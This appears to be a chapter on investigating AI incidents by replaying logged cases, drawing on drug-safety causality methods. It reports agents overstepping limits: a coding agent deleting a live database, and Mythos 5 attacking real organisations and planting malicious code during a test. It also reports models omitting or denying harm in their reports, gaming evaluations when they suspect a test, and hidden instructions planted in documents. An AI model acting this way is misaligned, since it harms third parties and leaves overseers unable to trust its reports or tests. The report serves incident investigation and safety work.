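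The World Health Organization's system uses similar evidence but relies on judgement instead of points. *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions* lists its categories as certain, probable, possible, unlikely and unclassifiable. In that study, a geriatrician and a pharmacist rated each case separately, discussed their disagreements, and consulted a third expert when they still could not agree.

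Assessors often disagree. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used the Naranjo score on the same 40 cases. Their overall agreement was 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Pairs of investigators chose the same category in 43% to 93% of cases.

The choice of method also affects the rating. Only 8 of the investigators' 280 Naranjo ratings were "definite", compared with 125 when they rated the same cases with a new tool. For this reason, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) compared ten such methods in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*.

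### Why one AI case can be enough

An investigator who has a model's weights and the recorded input can rerun the model on that input a thousand times without hurting anyone. The investigator can also remove one suspected cause and see whether the behaviour stops. Copies of the same weights are identical, so a fault that one hospital confirms is present in every other copy. A drug regulator might need dozens of reports even to suspect that a drug was at fault, because patients differ from one another.

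*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes offline reconstructions of 96 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. In one of these incidents, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database. According to the incident report, the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. The researchers rebuilt this setup, along with a control in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

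Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of the control runs. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a Naranjo score, but it shows only that the reported cause *can* produce the harm. The researchers did not have the companies' logs, and few of the reports named the model involved.

An investigator with a full log can rerun the model from the step where it went wrong. Wang and colleagues did this for 208 harmful runs, having the same model choose the first harmful step again five times with everything before it unchanged. They classed only 14 of the 208 as rare slips, which the model seldom repeated. Most of the runs involved ordinary hazards that the model overlooked, so the result may not hold for deliberate concealment. But it suggests that one well-documented case will often be enough to establish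 a fault.

### What a replay needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records investigators need to reconstruct an incident. The table covers the main ones and adds common obstacles.

| Needed for the replay | Common obstacle |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, including any fine-tuning | The site has replaced the model and deleted the old copy |
| The system prompt and the software around the model | Staff have edited them without keeping the earlier version |
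| The whole prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation | It contains patient data or classified text |
| Everything the tools returned | The log shows that the model queried a database but not what came back |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed | Nobody recorded them |

The hospital can keep the prompt private if its own engineers run the replay. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a redacted log in the report and keeping the full one for investigators. The hospital also has to keep the full log long enough for investigators to use it. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs on its own service for 30 days by default, and it had agreements with some customers to keep nothing. A hospital that deleted its logs after 30 days would have none left if a patient was harmed six weeks after the letter went out.

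The developer cannot replay the case on its own copy of the model, because fine-tuning changed the hospital's weights. But the hospital can run the same input through both the fine-tuned copy and the original model. If only the original includes the warning, the hospital's training probably introduced the fault.

Agents are harder to replay than models that only write text. If the agent searches a different table during the replay, the log contains no response to that search. The investigator then has to simulate the database, and every invented response makes the replay less like the original.

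### How many times to run it

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then usually draws one at random. The temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable one, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

Replaying a prompt on a quiet test server could give a different answer from the one a busy server gave. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its sums. This slightly changes the rounding, which is enough to change a close choice between two tokens. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small open-weight model answered one fixed prompt at zero temperature. When the server ran eight copies of the prompt together,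 the answer differed from the 58th token onwards compared with running the prompt alone. Batches of 32 and 128 made no difference.

An investigator should therefore run the case many times. As with unreported events, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss a behaviour of probability *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test of Claude Mythos 5 provides a realistic value of *p*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model internet access and a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The top row of the table uses that rate.

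| Chance per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21% | 91% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Someone who reran the AISI exercise once would most likely have seen nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues calculate that even 15 clean runs are compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of about 20%.

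The bottom row may not apply to the hospital whose model suppresses one warning in 100,000 letters, because that rate is an average over all letters and the replay uses the one letter that went wrong. If an unusual combination of drugs triggers the fault, the model may omit the warning nearly every time it gets that input. If the fault is random and equally likely in any letter, a thousand replays will probably not reproduce it. Replaying the letter is therefore also a way to find out which kind of fault it is.

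### When the fault does not come back

The five current models failed to reproduce 51 of the 108 test cases that Wang and colleagues built from the 96 incidents. Older or weaker models made the reported mistake in 23 of the 51, so newer models seem to have stopped making it. Another 16 could be reproduced after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product that the report had left out. In four of the attacks, for example, the harm depended on the product's interface automatically loading an image in the agent's reply, which sent private data to the attacker. The other 12 were never reproduced, but Wang and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the reports false.

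Misaligned behaviour can also disappear because the model recognises a test and acts differently in response. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call this evaluation gaming and report that it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The result is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), as reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

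A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to the post, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI, which ran the tests, disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

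How much this weakens the evidence from a failed replay depends on how exact the replay was. If the investigator feeds in exactly the recorded text, the model cannot tell the replay from the original, because the text is all it receives. The model may recognise the replay if the investigator changes something, for example by replacing patients' names, imitating a database or writing an unclassified version of a secret case. Even an invented patient called John Smith, born on 1 January, may be enough to reveal the test. Developers with less access to the original data have to invent more of the replay, so their negative results will be less trustworthy.

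A positive result is more robust. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In the simulations, as in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets weren't real, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

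### Separating misalignment from error, misuse and tampering

A military command investigating the borrowed password should copy the weights, the logs and the state of both databases before anyone updates the model or changes the password.

Tampering is the quickest cause to check. An engineer compares the checksum of the weights with the developer's, or with the command's own record if the command has fine-tuned the model, and compares the system prompt with the approved version. Somebody may also have tampered with what the agent read, such as by hiding instructions in a document. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that such text may exist only briefly, so the log has to include what the agent read as well as what it did. A tamper-evident log would also show whether anyone had edited it.

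The investigator then looks for misuse in the analyst's instructions and for mistakes in how people set the system up. Set-up mistakes can closely resemble misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, so at least part of the blame belongs to whoever configured the test.

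If the cause is still unclear, the investigator can change one thing at a time and replay the case after each change.

| Change | Likely cause if the agent stops using the password |
|---|---|
| Swap the command's copy for the developer's original weights | Tampering or local fine-tuning |
| Delete a document that came from outside | Hidden instructions in the document |
| Remove the analyst's demand to finish by any means | Misuse, or a badly worded task |
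| State next to the password whose it is and what using it would do | Error, because the agent had missed the problem |
| Remove only the signs that nobody will check the log | Misalignment |

Any added text can alter a model's output, so Wang and colleagues also tried a neutral note of the same length. In 63 of their 208 harmful runs, the harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it. In 53, a warning had the same effect whether it came early or late, which suggests that the model had not recognised the hazard. More than one change worked in 62 runs, so an investigator shouldn't expect every case to have a single cause.

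Error and misalignment remain the hardest to separate. In 42 of the runs, the model went ahead despite a warning it could see. This doesn't establish misalignment, because a model can read a warning without connecting it to its next step. When Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful transcripts, it found none in which the agent's own text named the hazard before the agent acted. But an agent that states no bad intent may still be misaligned, because, as Ezell and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning isn't always the reasoning behind its actions.

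The omission from the agent's report is also weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, but in many of these it probably hadn't noticed any harm. The investigator could check whether the agent omits permitted steps equally often. If it reports permitted steps faithfully and omits only forbidden ones, mainly when nobody seems to be checking, the omissions are hard to explain as errors.

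Some cases will remain uncertain, and the categories used for suspected drug reactions would suit them well. Two assessors could independently rate misalignment as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. A developer could start using its own tests to look for the fault well before anyone was certain.

### Getting a correction to offline sites

A confirmed fault needs a warning at once and usually a new version of the model later. A warning can reach an air-gapped site within a day because somebody can carry in a page of text or read it over the phone. A new version may take months because the developer has to train and test it.

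In the meantime, each site needs a temporary fix. The easiest is to add a rule to the prompt, but that may not work well. Wang and colleagues tried several fixes on the incidents that each model repeated most reliably, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs. When the user's message restated the rule, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of runs. Adding a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. With the note, harm occurred in 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in at most 62% of runs for the other models.

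Restrictions outside the model were more dependable. In a separate set of runs, the models caused no harm when a simulated user had to approve risky actions, though one of them then finished only 7 of 27 tasks. In the case of the borrowed password, the command could move its passwords to where the agent can't read them. A hospital could check every letter against a drug-interaction database, or go back to an older version of the model if that version lacks the fault.

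Permanent corrections to medical software can be slow to reach the devices in use, even though manufacturers can usually fix recalled software without having the device returned. In 2017 Abbott issued a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The update took around three minutes, but each patient had to visit a clinic to get it. In 2020 Becton Dickinson recalled about 774,000 infusion pumps, partly because of software errors, and the FDA did not clear the corrected system until July 2023.

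Recalls are also often incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that companies in many of the most serious device recalls couldn't locate or correct every device. Hospitals can be slow to install a fix even when it is free. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited that May. Britain's health service sent its hospitals two alerts in between, but the attack still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts.

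A few sites that never update can eventually matter more than the delay at all the others. In the earlier example, 200 hospitals had two events a day between them. Suppose 180 of them adopt the corrected model, with half of those still on the old one switching each month. Those 180 would have about 78 more events in total, while the 20 that never switched would have 73 every year.

An air-gapped network adds further steps. Somebody has to bring in the new model, a very large file, on a disk or through a one-way link, scan it, and check the developer's digital signature to make sure nobody has altered it. The site then tests the model before using it. Since the developer can't shut down the old model on a classified network, it keeps running until the customer replaces it. The developer won't know it has been replaced unless the site sends back the new model's checksum.

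Sites have good reason to test a new version, because it can fix one fault and keep another. When Wang and colleagues ran 63 of their cases on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It avoided the mistake in five cases where at least four of the earlier models had repeated it. Rerunning the whole collection costs only $0.54 to $47 per model. Because the developer will have known about the fault when training the new model, and the model may recognise a well-known case, sites should also try variations that the developer hasn't seen.

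### Open-weight copies

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it has no customer list to send them to. It can also take down the original file, but that doesn't affect the copies people already have. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its widely used image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users put copies back online. A court order or a change of licence would also leave existing copies in place.

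A search for the faulty file's checksum would also miss every copy that somebody had fine-tuned, compressed to run on cheaper hardware or merged with another model, even if the fault remained. A hospital that had trained its copy on its own records would have to repeat the training and the tests with the corrected version, and it might reasonably put that off if it had never seen the fault.

Hospitals could make themselves easier to reach by recording which base model each of their tools uses and subscribing to warnings from that model's developer, as many already do for ordinary software. Companies that sell products built on open-weight models could do the same and pass the warnings on to their customers. Neither measure would cover a copy that an employee had downloaded and set up without telling anyone.
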